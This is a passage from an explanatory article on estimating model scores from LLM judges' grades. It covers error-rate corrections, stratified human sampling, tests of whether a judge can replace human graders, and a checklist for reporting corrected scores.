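*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU whose answer key gives the true scores. On the biology questions, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows what an evaluator would have concluded from the grades of one judge, Mistral Large.

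| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse and gave it an interval that seemed to leave no doubt. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. With separate error rates, the interval reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to be useful. Weighted prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right, though even its interval missed the true value.

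Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models before sharing error rates. This check can reveal some cases where sharing would be a mistake, but passing it doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and their difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

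A judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of answer from the same model, as they did between subjects in the university-level proofs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that includes these error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers.

### Choosing which answers people grade

All these corrections require the human-graded answers to be representative of the rest. Suppose the experts in the proof example choose short proofs because they are quicker to check, and the judge over-credits short proofs by 5 points instead of 13.6. Prediction-powered inference would then report 13.6% instead of 5%, and its confidence interval would not account for this error. Rechecking only rejected answers, as in the CORE-Bench review, also violates this requirement.

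The sample has to be random, but not every answer needs the same chance of selection. In the example, an evaluator could draw 100 answers at random from those the judge accepted and 100 from those it rejected. If 26 of the accepted ones and none of the rejected ones turn out to be correct, the estimate is

0.186 × 26% + 0.814 × 0% = 4.8%.

The expected standard error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 for 200 answers drawn from the whole set. Uniform sampling would need nearly three times as many human grades to match this, because experts would spend more time confirming that obviously bad proofs are bad. The factor-of-two limit is for uniform sampling, so it doesn't apply here. The interval still needs care, because finding no correct proofs among 100 rejected ones is consistent with up to 3% of all rejected proofs being correct, which would add 2.4 points to the score.

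*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead selects answers to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. Other language models first score all the answers. The program then draws 20 random subsets of the size the evaluator's grading budget allows. It picks the subset in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them across all the answers, and people grade that subset. Across 15 datasets, this cut the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, or achieved the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer human grades. On one medical dataset, it would have saved about $1,040 of expert time.

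However, the estimate is no longer unbiased. The method uses the other models to identify a typical subset, and they may make the same mistakes as the judge. Two of the four statistics that Unell and colleagues used are rank correlations, which would be perfect even if the judge gave every answer one mark too many. The method helps an evaluator decide whether a judge is worth using, but a random sample is safer for correcting a score.

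On leaderboards based on human votes, the choice of which models to compare next can depend on the votes so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines such votes with a judge's predictions, which makes the rankings more precise or allows fewer costly comparisons. It also proves that reliable rankings require continued human sampling unless the judge predicts every human vote perfectly, and people's votes are too noisy for any judge to do that.

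### Can the judge replace a human grader?

Correcting an average doesn't show whether a judge's individual verdicts are good enough to replace a person's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test then leaves out each person in turn. It counts how often the judge agrees with the remaining people at least as well as the left-out person does, and how often that person agrees with them at least as well as the judge does.

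Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the test subtracts a handicap from each person's rate, such as 0.15 when the people are skilled graders or 0.20 when they are experts. The judge beats a person if its rate is significantly higher than this reduced rate after correcting for multiple comparisons. It passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Nagl and colleagues used this test on the German law exams, comparing their judges' marks with the blind reviewers' marks as well as the task author's. On the human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers and passed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each beat two and failed. The passing judges thus beat only one more reviewer than the failing ones, and each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 solutions. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. GPT-5.4-mini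 failed on the model-written solutions, but that result is also uncertain because there were only 15 of them.

Passing wouldn't guarantee that the judge's average was right. The law reviewers differed so much that a judge could give every exam 5 points too many and still pass.

The original test also needs the same people to grade every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly draws a random set of items and at least three human grades for each, replaces one of those grades with the judge's, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, the judge passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that disagreement rises by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

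Omar and colleagues tried 18 judges on 20 datasets, and the judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), though choosing the best of several attempts also makes passing by chance more likely. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is at least 0.2. Agreement among the law students who assessed the human-rights cases was below this threshold on comprehensiveness, at 0.09.

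### Reporting a judge-based score

Fiedler also gives a checklist for publishing scores from LLM judges. An evaluator should state whether a score is raw or corrected. For a corrected score, the evaluator should name the method, the number of human grades used, and whether those grades were given to the same model's answers. The report should include the judge's two error rates and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and say which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover.

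For the model in the proof example, the entry could read: "18.6% from the judge's grades; 5.0% after correction with expert grades of 200 randomly chosen answers (95% interval 2% to 8%)." If the judge is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than trying other corrections until one gives a favourable result.
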